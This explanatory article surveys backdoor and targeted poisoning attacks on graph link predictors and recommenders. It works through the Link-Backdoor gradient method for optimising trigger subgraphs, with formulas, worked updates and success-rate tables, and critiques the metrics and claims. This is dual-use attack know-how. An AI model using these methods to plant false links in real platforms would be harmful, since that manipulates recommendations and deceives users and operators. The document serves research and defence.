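# Backdoors and targeted poisoning in link prediction, knowledge graph embeddings and graph recommenders

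## What is link prediction, and what is a backdoor in it?

Link prediction is the task of estimating whether two members of a network are connected or will become connected. The network is represented as a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. The recorded edges are usually incomplete, because some connections exist but have not been observed, and others have not formed yet. A link predictor takes the recorded graph and scores how likely an edge is between two unjoined nodes. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as classifying a sample of node pairs as truly linked or not, given observed edges that are a subset of the true ones.

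On a social network, the nodes are people, the edges are friendships, and a high score for two unconnected people becomes a friend suggestion. In an online shop, the nodes are customers and products, the edges are purchases, and a high score becomes a recommendation. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which every edge is labelled with a relation. Each fact is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Link prediction on a knowledge graph fills in missing triples and has its own scoring functions.

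Anyone who can edit such a graph can try to steer the model's predictions. A fake account, an edited fact or an invented purchase changes the data the model learns from, and an attacker can choose those changes so that the model predicts a particular connection. The two nodes of that connection are called the target pair.

A computer stores the graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node, which describes that node. In Cora, a citation network that researchers often use for testing, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each paper's row in X has 1,433 entries describing its words.

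The simplest predictors use only A. They count the neighbours that two nodes share, on the assumption that people with many friends in common probably know each other. Graph neural networks (GNNs) instead learn a rule from the data. They compute a vector for each node by repeatedly mixing in the vectors of its neighbours.

### The graph autoencoder

*Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph autoencoder (GAE), the first target in much of the attack literature. Its encoder turns each node into a short vector z, and its decoder turns two such vectors into a link probability.

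The encoder first links every node to itself, so that a node's own features survive the mixing. It then replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of edges including the self-link, so a neighbour with thousands of connections counts for less than one with three. The encoder multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, W₀, and sets negative numbers to zero, an operation known as ReLU. A second round of neighbour averaging follows, with a second weight matrix W₁ and no ReLU. If S stands for the table of averaging weights, the whole encoder is

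Z = S · ReLU(S · X · W₀) · W₁

and row i of Z is the vector zᵢ. Kipf and Welling used 32 numbers per node after the first round and 16 after the second. Two rounds mean that zᵢ depends on everything within two steps of node i, and on nothing further away except through the edge counts in the weights.

The decoder has no weights to learn. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

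pᵢⱼ = sigmoid(zᵢ · zⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ·zⱼ))

An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12, so the model predicts a link when two vectors point the same way.

Training needs examples of both answers. The recorded edges supply the positives. For negatives, the usual practice is to draw node pairs at random from those that have no edge; Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, draw as many non-edges as there are edges. The training procedure then adjusts W₀ and W₁ to reduce the loss

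L = −(1/N) · [ Σ log pᵢⱼ over the edges + Σ log(1 − pᵢₖ) over the sampled non-edges ]

where N is the number of pairs in both sums together. The loss falls as edges get probabilities near 1 and non-edges get probabilities near 0. Kipf and Welling reached the same balance differently, by giving the terms for existing edges more weight, and named sampling as the alternative. Either way the adjacency matrix does two jobs, as the input to the encoder and as the answer key for the loss. An attacker who writes one false edge into the training graph has altered both.

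The design is ten years old but still in use. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, retuned it with current training practice and found that it matched or beat more elaborate recent predictors on standard benchmarks. They also worked out what the inner product measures. In a simplified GAE with one round of averaging, no learned weights, and orthogonal starting vectors of length one, zᵢ · zⱼ for an unlinked pair is the sum of 1/(dᵣ√(dᵢdⱼ)) over their shared neighbours r. This is a weighted version of the old common-neighbours heuristic. An unlinked pair with no shared neighbour scores exactly zero, and joining one new node to both makes the score positive. A trained GAE also uses feature similarities and learned weights, which make the effect less predictable. Still, a new common neighbour can raise a link's score in a model nobody has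 tampered with, which matters for every attack that works by adding nodes.

Attacks repeatedly target several models related to the GAE. The variational version (VGAE) draws each z from a probability distribution whose centre and spread the encoder computes. ARGA and ARVGA extend the GAE and VGAE, respectively, with a discriminator, a second network that pushes the vectors towards a preset distribution. Graph InfoClust (GIC) also uses information about which cluster of the graph a node belongs to.

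Researchers mostly train and test these models on one fixed graph. They hide some edges, train on the rest, and check whether the model recovers the hidden ones. Kipf and Welling hid 5% of the links for tuning and 10% for the final test. This is called transductive learning, because every node is present during training. In inductive learning, the model must handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent in training. A trained GAE can run on any graph whose nodes have the same features, because W₀ has one row per feature. But when nodes have no features, Kipf and Welling use the identity matrix as input, so W₀ has one row per node and no row for a node added later.

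The distinction affects what an attacker can do after training. Sun, Dai and Wu assume the fixed-graph setting. Their attack's extra node is already in the training graph, and only some of its edges are new at prediction time. Those new edges affect predictions only if the operator runs the encoder again on the edited graph. If a shop uses stored vectors, edges added later have no effect until the next update.

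### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which the attacker acts, and graph attacks fit this scheme well.

| Attack | What the attacker does before or during training | What the attacker does at prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Nothing | Alters the input until the existing model errs |
| Poisoning | Alters the training data | Nothing |
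| Backdoor | Puts a trigger into the training data, paired with the chosen answer | Adds the trigger to the target pair |

Suppose a seller wants a shop to recommend a certain blender to a certain customer. In an evasion attack, the seller waits until the shop has trained its model, then adds fake purchases that bring the customer and the blender closer together in the live graph. In a poisoning attack, the seller adds the fake purchases before training, and the trained model recommends the blender to that customer from then on. In a backdoor attack, the seller acts both before and after training. Before training, the seller plants an unusual pattern of fake accounts around a number of customer-product pairs and records those pairs as purchases, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with a link. After training, the seller reproduces the pattern around any chosen pair to make the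 model predict a link between them. The pattern is called the trigger, and it can consist of nodes, edges, features or a combination of them.

NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. In return for this extra control, the attacker need not know the target pairs in advance. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) describe another difference from evasion in *Link-Backdoor*, which they present as the first formulation of a backdoor attack on link prediction. An evasion attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged and has to search for a suitable change to each new input, whereas a backdoor alters the parameters so that a prepared trigger should be enough.

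Terminology varies. NIST uses the term "backdoor poisoning", and Sun, Dai and Wu class backdoors as a type of poisoning, since they usually get in through corrupted training data. It is still useful to reserve "poisoning" for attacks that need no trigger after training, because a poisoned model gives its wrong answer on the ordinary graph, where checking that link would reveal it, while a backdoored model gives its wrong answer only when the trigger is present.

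Two conditions capture this. Write f_c for the clean model, trained on untouched data, and f_b for the backdoored one. Let G be the ordinary graph, let G ⊕ g be the same graph after the attacker has attached trigger g to the target pair (u, v), and let T be the answer the attacker wants, which in most of this work is "linked". Then a backdoor attack aims for

f_b(G ⊕ g, u, v) = T

f_b(G, i, j) = f_c(G, i, j) for every pair (i, j)

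A backdoor must be effective, meaning that the model returns the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. It must also be stealthy, so the backdoored model should behave like the clean one when the trigger is absent. Zheng and colleagues also cap how many edges and feature values the trigger may use, since an attacker with no limit could surround the target pair with fake data. In practice nobody achieves stealth exactly, and Sun, Dai and Wu require only that the two models' accuracy be as close as possible.

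*Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of the wider field, states the stealth condition using the correct label instead of the clean model's output. The two versions differ wherever the clean model is wrong. Zheng and colleagues' version better describes something meant to go unnoticed, because it requires a perfect backdoor to reproduce the clean model's mistakes too.

Neither condition restricts f_c(G ⊕ g, u, v), the clean model's output when the trigger is present. The common-neighbour arithmetic shows that the clean model can also predict a link there. Both conditions can then hold even if no backdoor was planted during training, so the definition includes some cases that are really evasion.

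### What the attacker can see and change

How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers study this to learn how bad the worst case is, though they don't expect it to be the norm. It is plausible for backdoors, however. Yang and colleagues list an insider, an outside contractor who trains the model for the owner, and a stranger who uploads a ready-made model to a public repository, all of whom would have direct access to the model.

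In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it queries. NIST and Yang and colleagues both describe a range of gray-box cases between black-box and white-box attacks. Papers on link prediction use "black-box" more loosely. Zheng and colleagues use it for an attacker who may modify part of the training data but cannot obtain the model's structure or parameters. Sun, Dai and Wu also call their setting black-box, yet their attacker can read the training graph, including its edges and node features, and can add nodes and edges. Yang and colleagues treat access to training data as a mark of a gray-box attack, so by their criterion this attacker is gray-box. A competitor who creates a few accounts in a shop would have less access than this attacker, because they would see far less than the full purchase graph.

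An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on the same or similar data. Because the attacker can fully inspect the surrogate, they can compute how each change to a trigger would shift its scores and pick the best one. They then plant the trigger in the target's training data, relying on the two models having learned similar things, which they often have. According to NIST's summary of earlier work, whether an attack carries over from one model to another depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

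### Measuring an attack

Papers report one or two numbers for each condition. For effectiveness the main one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked target pairs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. It needs a cut-off above which a score counts as a predicted link. Take five target pairs, none of them truly linked, with a cut-off of 0.5 and invented scores:

| Target pair | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
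|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Four of the five pairs end above the cut-off, so the ASR is 80%. But pair 4 was above it from the start, so the ASR counts an error that the clean model already made as a success for the attacker. Zheng and colleagues define ASR in two different ways. Their formula divides successful attacks by all attacked pairs, as Sun, Dai and Wu's does, but their wording divides by only the pairs that the clean model had predicted correctly. Here that leaves three successes out of four, or 75%. The gap grows with the number of false links that the clean model predicts.

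Average misclassification confidence (AMC) is the mean score of the successful attacks. In the table it is (0.91 + 0.74 + 0.66 + 0.58) / 4, or about 0.72. It distinguishes an attack that pushes scores far above the cut-off from one that pushes them just past it. This difference matters because a shop that shows each customer ten products may have hundreds with scores above 0.5, so a false link at 0.58 might never be shown.

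Stealth calls for a measure of how well the model does its ordinary work, and the usual choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The name comes from a plot of true positives against false positives, but there is a simpler reading: AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real link outscores a randomly chosen non-link, with ties counting half. If n comparisons produce n′ wins and n″ ties,

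AUC = (n′ + 0.5 n″) / n

Suppose three hidden edges score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-edges score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of an edge and a non-edge, the edge scores higher in seven and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and calculating AUC doesn't require a cut-off. In 2016, Kipf and Welling's GAE reached an AUC of 0.910 on Cora with node features and 0.843 without them.

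The benign performance drop (BPD) is the clean model's AUC minus the backdoored model's AUC, both measured on data without triggers. If the backdoored model scored the third hidden edge at 0.3 instead of 0.4, the tie would become a loss and its AUC would be 7 / 9, or 0.78. The BPD would then be about 0.056, which papers report as 5.6%. A negative BPD means the backdoored model did slightly better on the trigger-free data, which can happen by chance from one training run to the next.

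A small BPD is weaker evidence of stealth than it looks. Real networks are sparse, and *Inconsistency of evaluation metrics in link prediction* (2024) cites earlier objections that AUC is inadequate when one class is much larger than the other. Cora has about 3.66 million unlinked pairs, roughly 670 for every edge, but the usual test set contains equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. If a tampered model moved 300 false pairs above every real link in its ranking, its AUC over all unlinked pairs would fall by less than 0.0001, but anyone who checked its first 300 predictions would find them all false.

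## How do link backdoors differ from those on node and graph classifiers?

The first backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, in 2020, targeted classifiers, which label whole graphs or single nodes. Zheng and colleagues argue that these attacks do not carry over to link prediction. Their argument depends on where the trigger sits and what it has to influence.

### Triggers for whole graphs and single nodes

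A graph classifier takes a complete graph, such as a molecule, and outputs one label, such as "toxic". It first computes a vector for every node, much as a GAE does. A readout step then pools these vectors into one, for instance by adding them up, and the classifier predicts the label from the pooled vector.

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses a random subgraph as the trigger. The attacker generates it with the Erdős–Rényi model, choosing a number of nodes and connecting each pair with a fixed probability, which is set to the desired density. To poison a training graph, the attacker picks that many of its nodes at random, replaces the connections among them with the trigger's, and changes the graph's label to the target label. After training, the attacker inserts the same subgraph into a test graph. In one dataset, each graph is a Twitter user's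 circle of contacts, and the label states whether the user is fake. A trigger 30% as large as the average graph produced the target label on 90% of the test graphs, and accuracy on clean graphs fell by 3 percentage points.

Random placement works because the readout takes in every node. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much the trigger's position matters. They used a tool that estimates each node's contribution to a prediction, and put the trigger on the most important, least important, or random nodes. On GIN, a common GNN architecture, all three placements succeeded more than 93% of the time, and the least important nodes did about as well as random ones. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still picks its trigger nodes at random.

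Node classification usually works on one large graph in which each node has its own label, such as a paper's topic. The attacker wants to change one node's label, so the trigger has to be on that node or close to it. Xu and colleagues put it in the node's features by setting a tenth of the entries to 1, and reached a success rate of over 84%. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead attaches a small subgraph to the node. On a social network, this could be a group of fake accounts that link to the victim. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) gives the example of a company's Facebook page that the model labels as a government page after a few malicious pages follow it.

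*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the graph trojaning attack (GTA), an early attack on both node and graph classifiers. GTA uses a neural network to design a different trigger subgraph for each target. It succeeded more than 91.4% of the time on whole graphs and more than 69.1% of the time on nodes. Yang and colleagues describe the node version as aiming to flip the classification of every node within K steps of the trigger, where K is the number of rounds of neighbour averaging.

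### What changes when the output is a link

A GAE scores a pair of nodes, u and v, by the inner product of their vectors. If u and v have no edge between them and the attacker joins a new node to u only, the new node is at least three steps from v. The encoder averages over two steps, so the new node's features cannot enter v's vector, and the trigger can change the score only through u's vector.

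For a node classifier, changing one vector is enough. The classifier has a fixed direction for each label, and the trigger needs to push the node's vector towards the direction of the attacker's label. "Linked" has no such direction. It is a relation between two vectors, and a push that brings u closer to one node may take it further from another. Let t be the change that the trigger makes to a vector. If it reaches one end, the new score before the sigmoid is

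(z_u + t) · z_v = z_u · z_v + t · z_v

and the added term can be positive or negative, depending on v. If the trigger makes the same change at both ends, the score is

(z_u + t) · (z_v + t) = z_u · z_v + t · (z_u + z_v) + t · t

The last term is always positive and grows with the square of the push, so a large enough trigger at both ends makes the model predict a link for any pair. For example, z_u = (1, 0) and z_v = (−1, 1) have an inner product of −1, which gives a link probability of 0.27. Adding t = (2, 0) to z_u alone lowers the inner product to −3 and the probability to 0.05, while adding it to both vectors raises them to 3 and 0.95. A real encoder won't shift both vectors by exactly the same amount, because the averaging weights depend on each node's edge count. Like the shared-neighbour calculation, this arithmetic also holds for a clean model.

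This part of Zheng and colleagues' argument is sound. *Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on graphs that change over time, had already made a similar point, that a graph's label depends on its global structure while a link depends on the structure around it, so a change elsewhere may not affect the link. Random placement is impractical for links because, on Cora, four randomly chosen nodes include both ends of a given pair only about once in 611,000 tries.

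Link backdoors also differ because a false link is usually both a training label and part of the encoder's input, whereas changing a node's topic label leaves the input graph unchanged. When the false link joins u and v, the encoder averages u's features into v's vector and v's into u's. Sun and colleagues poison their training graph this way. During training, the model can use both the trigger and the false edge to predict the link, but only the trigger will be present at prediction time.

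The same problem affects honest training. *Refined Edge Usage of Graph Neural Networks for Edge Prediction* (2022) points out that a training graph already contains the answers the model is supposed to predict, which encourages overfitting. *FakeEdge* (2022) measured the effect by training a classifier to tell whether a real link's vector came from the training data or the test data, and the classifier separated the two well. Some systems therefore hide the answers. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes accounting software that categorizes transactions by predicting links. In each pass over the data, training picks about 5% of the known links as answers and removes those edges from the graph before the GNN processes it.

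This kind of masking could help an attacker. Hiding the false edge leaves the trigger as the main sign that the poisoned pair should be linked, and makes the training example look just like the later attack. Training on the same poisoned graph with and without masking would show whether masking helps.

Zheng and colleagues also object that attacks on node classifiers use node features as the trigger, whereas links have no features to alter. Xu and colleagues' attack does use node features, but GTA uses subgraphs. The lack of link features is also a weak obstacle, since a link predictor uses the features of both end nodes and their neighbours. Sun and colleagues exploit this in their attack, where the trigger is an added node with an unusual set of features, joined to both ends of the pair.

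Link backdoors can also create negative examples that work against the attack. In graph classification, the attacker sets the label of every graph that carries the trigger, but in link prediction, one trigger node creates many pairs that the attacker did not choose. Suppose an attacker on Cora joins a trigger node to both ends of 27 separate pairs and records those pairs as links. The trigger node now has 54 neighbours, which form 1,431 pairs. All share the trigger, but only 27 are recorded links, so about 1,400 pairs are evidence that the trigger does not mean a link.

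Training mostly misses the evidence against the backdoor. Sampling as many non-edges as there are edges picks about one in 670 of Cora's unlinked pairs, which includes only about two of those 1,400 pairs. The model then trains on 27 examples that support the backdoor for every two that contradict it. Kipf and Welling's alternative, which keeps all the non-edges but weights the edges more heavily, produces almost the same ratio. Random sampling is used to handle sparse graphs, but it also protects the attacker from the trigger's side effects.

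Finally, a classifier chooses among a few classes. In the Cora citation dataset, for example, each paper has one of seven topics, and a backdoor succeeds if the attacker's topic scores highest. Many link predictors instead rank candidate links, so a false link is useful to the attacker only if it scores higher than thousands of others.

### Two older attacks, adapted to links

Zheng and colleagues had no earlier backdoor on fixed-graph link prediction to compare theirs with, so they adapted two from classification: GTA and Zhang and colleagues' random subgraph, which they call the Erdős–Rényi backdoor (ERB), with an edge probability of 0.8. They built each trigger from both nodes of the target pair and other nodes in the graph.

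A simple baseline adds new nodes to the graph, gives them features copied at random from existing nodes, and joins them at random to the target pair. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the benign performance drop in brackets. The last row averages results over all 25 combinations of five models and five datasets. Cora_ML is a related citation network with 2,810 papers.

| Model and dataset | ERB | GTA | Random new nodes |
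|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, Cora | 58.33 (2.98) | 49.55 (5.87) | 77.38 (4.25) |
| GIC, Cora | 33.38 (1.14) | 68.65 (10.29) | 34.52 (0.73) |
| GIC, Cora_ML | 42.79 (1.32) | 94.75 (16.77) | 41.98 (1.70) |
| Average of 25 | 56.0 (4.2) | 62.1 (7.4) | 61.4 (4.3) |

The older attacks, ERB and GTA, can be used on link prediction after one change to where the trigger goes, but they work poorly. On Cora with a GAE, both did worse than triggers made of random new nodes, although all three kinds of trigger touched both ends of the target link. Touching both ends is therefore not enough for a reliable attack. The experiment can't show whether it is necessary, because Zheng and colleagues did not run ERB or GTA with the target pair left out of the trigger. The distance argument suggests that it is, and that argument is strong for a two-round encoder and a trigger attached at one end.

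ERB probably does worse than random new nodes because its trigger uses nodes that already have neighbours, and the encoder mixes those neighbours' features into the trigger. New nodes don't add this noise. Zheng and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own attack, whose success fell by 14.72 points on average when they built its trigger from existing nodes. With a GAE, random new nodes beat ERB on four of the five datasets, but across all the models the advantage shrinks to about five points.

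On Cora_ML, GTA succeeded 94.75% of the time against GIC but lowered the model's AUC from 93.51% to about 76.7%, a loss that anyone who tested the model on clean data would notice. The problem is not limited to GTA, since Zheng and colleagues' own attack lowered GIC's AUC by 18.10 points on the same dataset. The two random triggers barely harmed GIC but succeeded less than half the time. GIC uses the clusters in a graph, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the many triggers in the training data disrupt its clustering.

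GTA's learned design also gained little for the extra computation. One update of the trigger on Cora took 30.2 seconds, against 0.035 for ERB, yet GTA's average success rate was within a point of that of random new nodes. This may be partly because Xi and colleagues originally train the trigger to make an altered graph's vector resemble those of graphs with the attacker's label, and link prediction offers no such set of vectors to match.

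GTA might do better against link predictors with more poisoned pairs, however. On node classification, Dai and colleagues measured its success rate on a large citation network at 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 2,400. On Cora with a GAE, even the false links that counted as successes scored only just above the cut-off, averaging 0.59 for ERB and 0.58 for GTA.

### Users and items

Recommenders pose the same difficulty as link predictors because they also score pairs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* that earlier graph backdoors act on a single node or a single graph, whereas a recommender compares a user's vector with an item's. A trigger therefore has to affect both vectors.

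The attack is harder in a recommender's graph because every edge joins a user to an item, so a fake user cannot link directly to a customer. But it can buy both the target product and something the customer already owns. The fake user is then one step from the product and two steps from the customer, so two rounds of averaging carry its vector to both.

This detour also carries the trigger to customers the attacker has no interest in, because everyone else who owns the second product is two steps from the fake user too. If the product is popular, the trigger reaches thousands of them. Li and colleagues treat this spread as a separate problem from reaching both ends of the link, which is why they use one fake user for all the target items instead of one for each.

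## How does an optimised subgraph trigger create a false link?

A link trigger has to shift the vectors of both nodes in the target pair, and randomly assembled triggers do this unreliably. Zheng and colleagues' attack, Link-Backdoor, instead uses the link predictor's gradients to calculate which edges and features the trigger should have. A gradient is the rate at which a model's error changes as one number in the calculation increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, and Link-Backdoor also uses them to adjust the data.

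### Building the trigger

The attacker picks two unlinked nodes, u and v, and adds a few new nodes to the graph. The main experiments use two new nodes, a and b, and the trigger is the subgraph formed by u, v, a and b. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and any edge that touches a new node, but does not change existing nodes' features or the links among them. On a social network, this means registering two fake profiles and befriending people, which is much easier than breaking into someone else's account.

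Only five edges meet this condition: a–u, a–v, b–u, b–v and a–b. Zheng and colleagues allow up to five trigger edges, so their limit never restricts the attack.

In the white-box version, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the link predictor on clean data, so that its gradients are informative. When this training was too short, the resulting triggers worked poorly.
2. The attacker selects a number of unlinked pairs, attaches a trigger with random edges to them, and records each pair as linked.
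3. Training continues. After the first 100 passes over the data, the attacker stops at regular intervals, uses the current gradients to improve the trigger, and puts the new version into the training graph.
4. Once training is over, the attacker joins the new nodes to a target pair in the same arrangement, and the model should predict a link.

Step 3 repeats because each update fits the trigger to the current weights, and the training that follows changes those weights. The first update runs on a model that has learned to predict links normally, so the attacker is in effect designing an evasion attack.

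To improve the trigger, the attacker needs a measure of how far it is from working. Zheng and colleagues use the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the attacker's answer:

L = (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − T)²

N is the number of target pairs, pₙ is the model's link probability for pair n with the trigger attached, and T is 1, meaning "linked". A pair with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the sum, and one with 0.9 adds 0.01.

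The attacker computes the gradient of L for each permitted edge and each feature of the new nodes. The adjacency matrix stores every edge twice, as Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ, and the two entries can have different gradients, because one carries j's features to i and the other carries i's features to j. The attacker averages them into a single gradient per edge, hᵢⱼ, and applies the update

Aᵢⱼ ← clip(Aᵢⱼ − sign(hᵢⱼ))

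Xₐₖ ← clip(Xₐₖ − α · sign(∂L/∂Xₐₖ))

where Xₐₖ is feature k of new node a. The sign function returns 1 for a positive gradient, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The clip function raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. The step size α is 1 when features are either present or absent, as in Cora.

### One update, worked through

For a single target pair, the gradient has a simple link to the inner product. If s = z_u · z_v and p = sigmoid(s), then

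∂L/∂s = −2p(1 − p)²

∂L/∂s is always negative, so an edge has a negative gradient whenever strengthening it would raise the inner product. Suppose the model currently gives the pair a probability of 0.3, which makes ∂L/∂s about −0.294, and the random starting trigger contains the edges a–u, b–v and a–b. The effects in the second column are invented, and multiplying them by −0.294 gives each edge's gradient.

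| Edge | Effect on the inner product | Gradient of L | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–u | +0.15 | −0.044 | 1 | 1 |
| a–v | +0.20 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| b–u | −0.05 | +0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| b–v | −0.08 | +0.024 | 1 | 0 |
| a–b | +0.03 | −0.009 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker adds a–v and removes b–v, so a becomes a common neighbour of u and v, and b is attached only to a. The update sets each edge it considers to present or absent according to the sign of its gradient. The other three edges already had the value this gives, so they don't change.

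The attacker changes features by the same rule, adding a word that node a lacks if its gradient is negative and deleting a word that node a contains if its gradient is positive. Node b still affects u and v after losing its edge to v, because its features reach them through node a in the second round of averaging.

The rule is fast but crude. It treats a gradient of −0.009 the same as one of −0.059. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change in one entry while everything else stays fixed, but the update switches many whole edges on or off at once. The combined result may be worse than the separate gradients suggest, though the attacker can try to correct it by repeating the update.

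The changes to features could be conspicuous. If half of a node's feature gradients were negative, one update would give a fake Cora paper about 700 of the 1,433 words. Zheng and colleagues limit feature changes in their definition of the attack, but their update formula doesn't select which changes to keep within that limit, and their listed settings give a limit only for edges.

They also argue theoretically that the trigger can plant a backdoor. They write out the gradients for the encoder's two weight matrices and point out that the altered graph and features appear in both, so the trigger influences what the model learns. This is true of any change to the training data, so it doesn't show that the model will learn to associate the trigger with a link, or that its other predictions will stay accurate.

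### How much data the attack changes

Zheng and colleagues set Link-Backdoor's poisoning rate to 0.1 but don't say what it is a fraction of. A tenth of Cora's nodes would mean about 271 poisoned pairs, and a tenth of its edges about 543. Sun and colleagues count poisoned pairs as a share of nodes, and compare their results at 1% with Link-Backdoor's at 10%. On Cora, Sun and colleagues' attack needs 27 pairs, which could be a tenth or a twentieth of what Link-Backdoor uses.

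It is also unclear whether all poisoned pairs share the same two new nodes. The formulas describe one trigger on one pair. Zheng and colleagues report that the injected nodes make up 0.05% of a graph on average, which matches two nodes in total. But two nodes shared by 271 pairs could each have several hundred neighbours, in a network where the average paper has four. If each pair had its own two nodes, the attacker would be adding 542 fake papers to a graph of 2,708. Either version would be much easier to notice than the single triggers that Zheng and colleagues illustrate as evidence of concealment.

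Sun and colleagues argue that the trigger is easy to detect because it is a dense subgraph. With all five edges and the false link in place, every pair of the four nodes is connected. But small groups of mutual friends are common on social networks, so this alone is weak grounds for suspicion. The number of triggers, and the hubs they may create, would be a better clue.

In tests on VGAE and ARGA, attack success on the four sparser graphs peaked at poisoning rates of around 5% to 10%, so poisoning more pairs did not always help.

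### Results on five graphs

The main experiments, from 2022, used the citation networks Cora, Cora_ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the computer-science graph CS. Citeseer is about as large as Cora, while Pubmed has 19,717 nodes and CS has 18,333. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the benign performance drop in brackets.

| Graph | GAE | VGAE | GIC | ARGA | ARVGA |
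|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.25 (2.82) | 83.22 (4.65) | 99.41 (9.92) | 92.56 (1.08) | 85.25 (2.49) |
| Cora_ML | 90.35 (3.65) | 87.54 (2.91) | 100.00 (18.10) | 89.13 (4.69) | 88.25 (3.37) |
| Citeseer | 82.85 (3.13) | 89.59 (8.51) | 99.86 (9.79) | 98.78 (4.97) | 81.55 (1.60) |
| Pubmed | 76.80 (1.47) | 85.21 (0.20) | 87.98 (10.86) | 83.25 (2.96) | 84.33 (0.04) |
| CS | 50.61 (1.13) | 67.26 (0.95) | 65.77 (0.99) | 63.52 (0.32) | 68.67 (2.86) |

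Zheng and colleagues report a mean success rate of 83.03%, though the 25 cells average 83.32%. They also report a mean drop of 4.14 points. Individual results vary widely around both means.

Much of the damage to normal predictions was in GIC, whose AUC fell by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the other four models. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against GIC on three graphs, but it lowered AUC by about 10 points on two of them and 18 on the third. On CS, AUC fell by only one point, but a third of the attacks failed. The attack was therefore never both reliable and well hidden on GIC. It came closest with ARVGA on Pubmed, where it succeeded 84% of the time and left AUC almost unchanged.

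The attack was least successful on CS, where its success rate averaged 63% and was only 51% against the GAE. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the graph's density is the cause, and the encoder's averaging weights support this explanation. Suppose a target node has four ordinary neighbours, each of which also has four, and the attacker adds two trigger nodes linked to each other and to both target nodes. In the first round of averaging, the trigger nodes supply about 32% of the total weight in the target node's new vector. If the target node and its ordinary neighbours have forty neighbours each, the share falls to about 14%.

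*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, attributes the failures to graph size instead, describing Link-Backdoor as computationally intensive and hard to scale. Pubmed is slightly larger than CS, yet the attack's success rate averaged 84% there, so size alone can't explain the failures. Sun and colleagues quote an even lower success rate of 39.02% for Link-Backdoor against a GAE on Physics, a graph with 34,493 nodes.

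Computing time is a fair objection to the gradient method on very large graphs, but it is overstated for the graphs tested here, where one update took 0.44 seconds on Cora and about 17 seconds on CS. Zheng and colleagues also tried to find triggers without gradients, using particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidate triggers (200 in their tests) and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far. It reached an average success rate of 79.5%, less than four percentage points below the gradient method, but each update took between 30 and 86 times as long, so the main advantage of gradients here is speed.

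Using new nodes made a larger difference. With existing nodes in the trigger, Zheng and colleagues measured a mean success rate of only 68.31%. Random triggers gained much less from new nodes, so noise from existing neighbours probably does not fully explain the difference. An attacker can also set a new node's features, and optimisation can take full advantage of this.

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares its attack with both the gradient and particle-swarm versions of Link-Backdoor, and reports that its own does better on Cora, CS and Physics. It tests the Link-Backdoor versions in an inductive setting, whereas Zheng and colleagues developed them on fixed graphs.

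### Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

In the black-box version, the attacker takes the gradients from a surrogate model trained on clean data. Zheng and colleagues used each of their five models as a surrogate for the others, and mean success fell by only 2.77 points.

Triggers designed on a surrogate model sometimes worked better than those designed on the target itself. Against VGAE on Cora_ML, triggers designed on GAE, ARGA and ARVGA beat those designed on VGAE by 0.69 to 3.58 points. GIC was at least as vulnerable to triggers designed on other models as to those designed on GIC itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIC's clustering helps it learn a trigger quickly but makes its gradients a poor guide for designing one.

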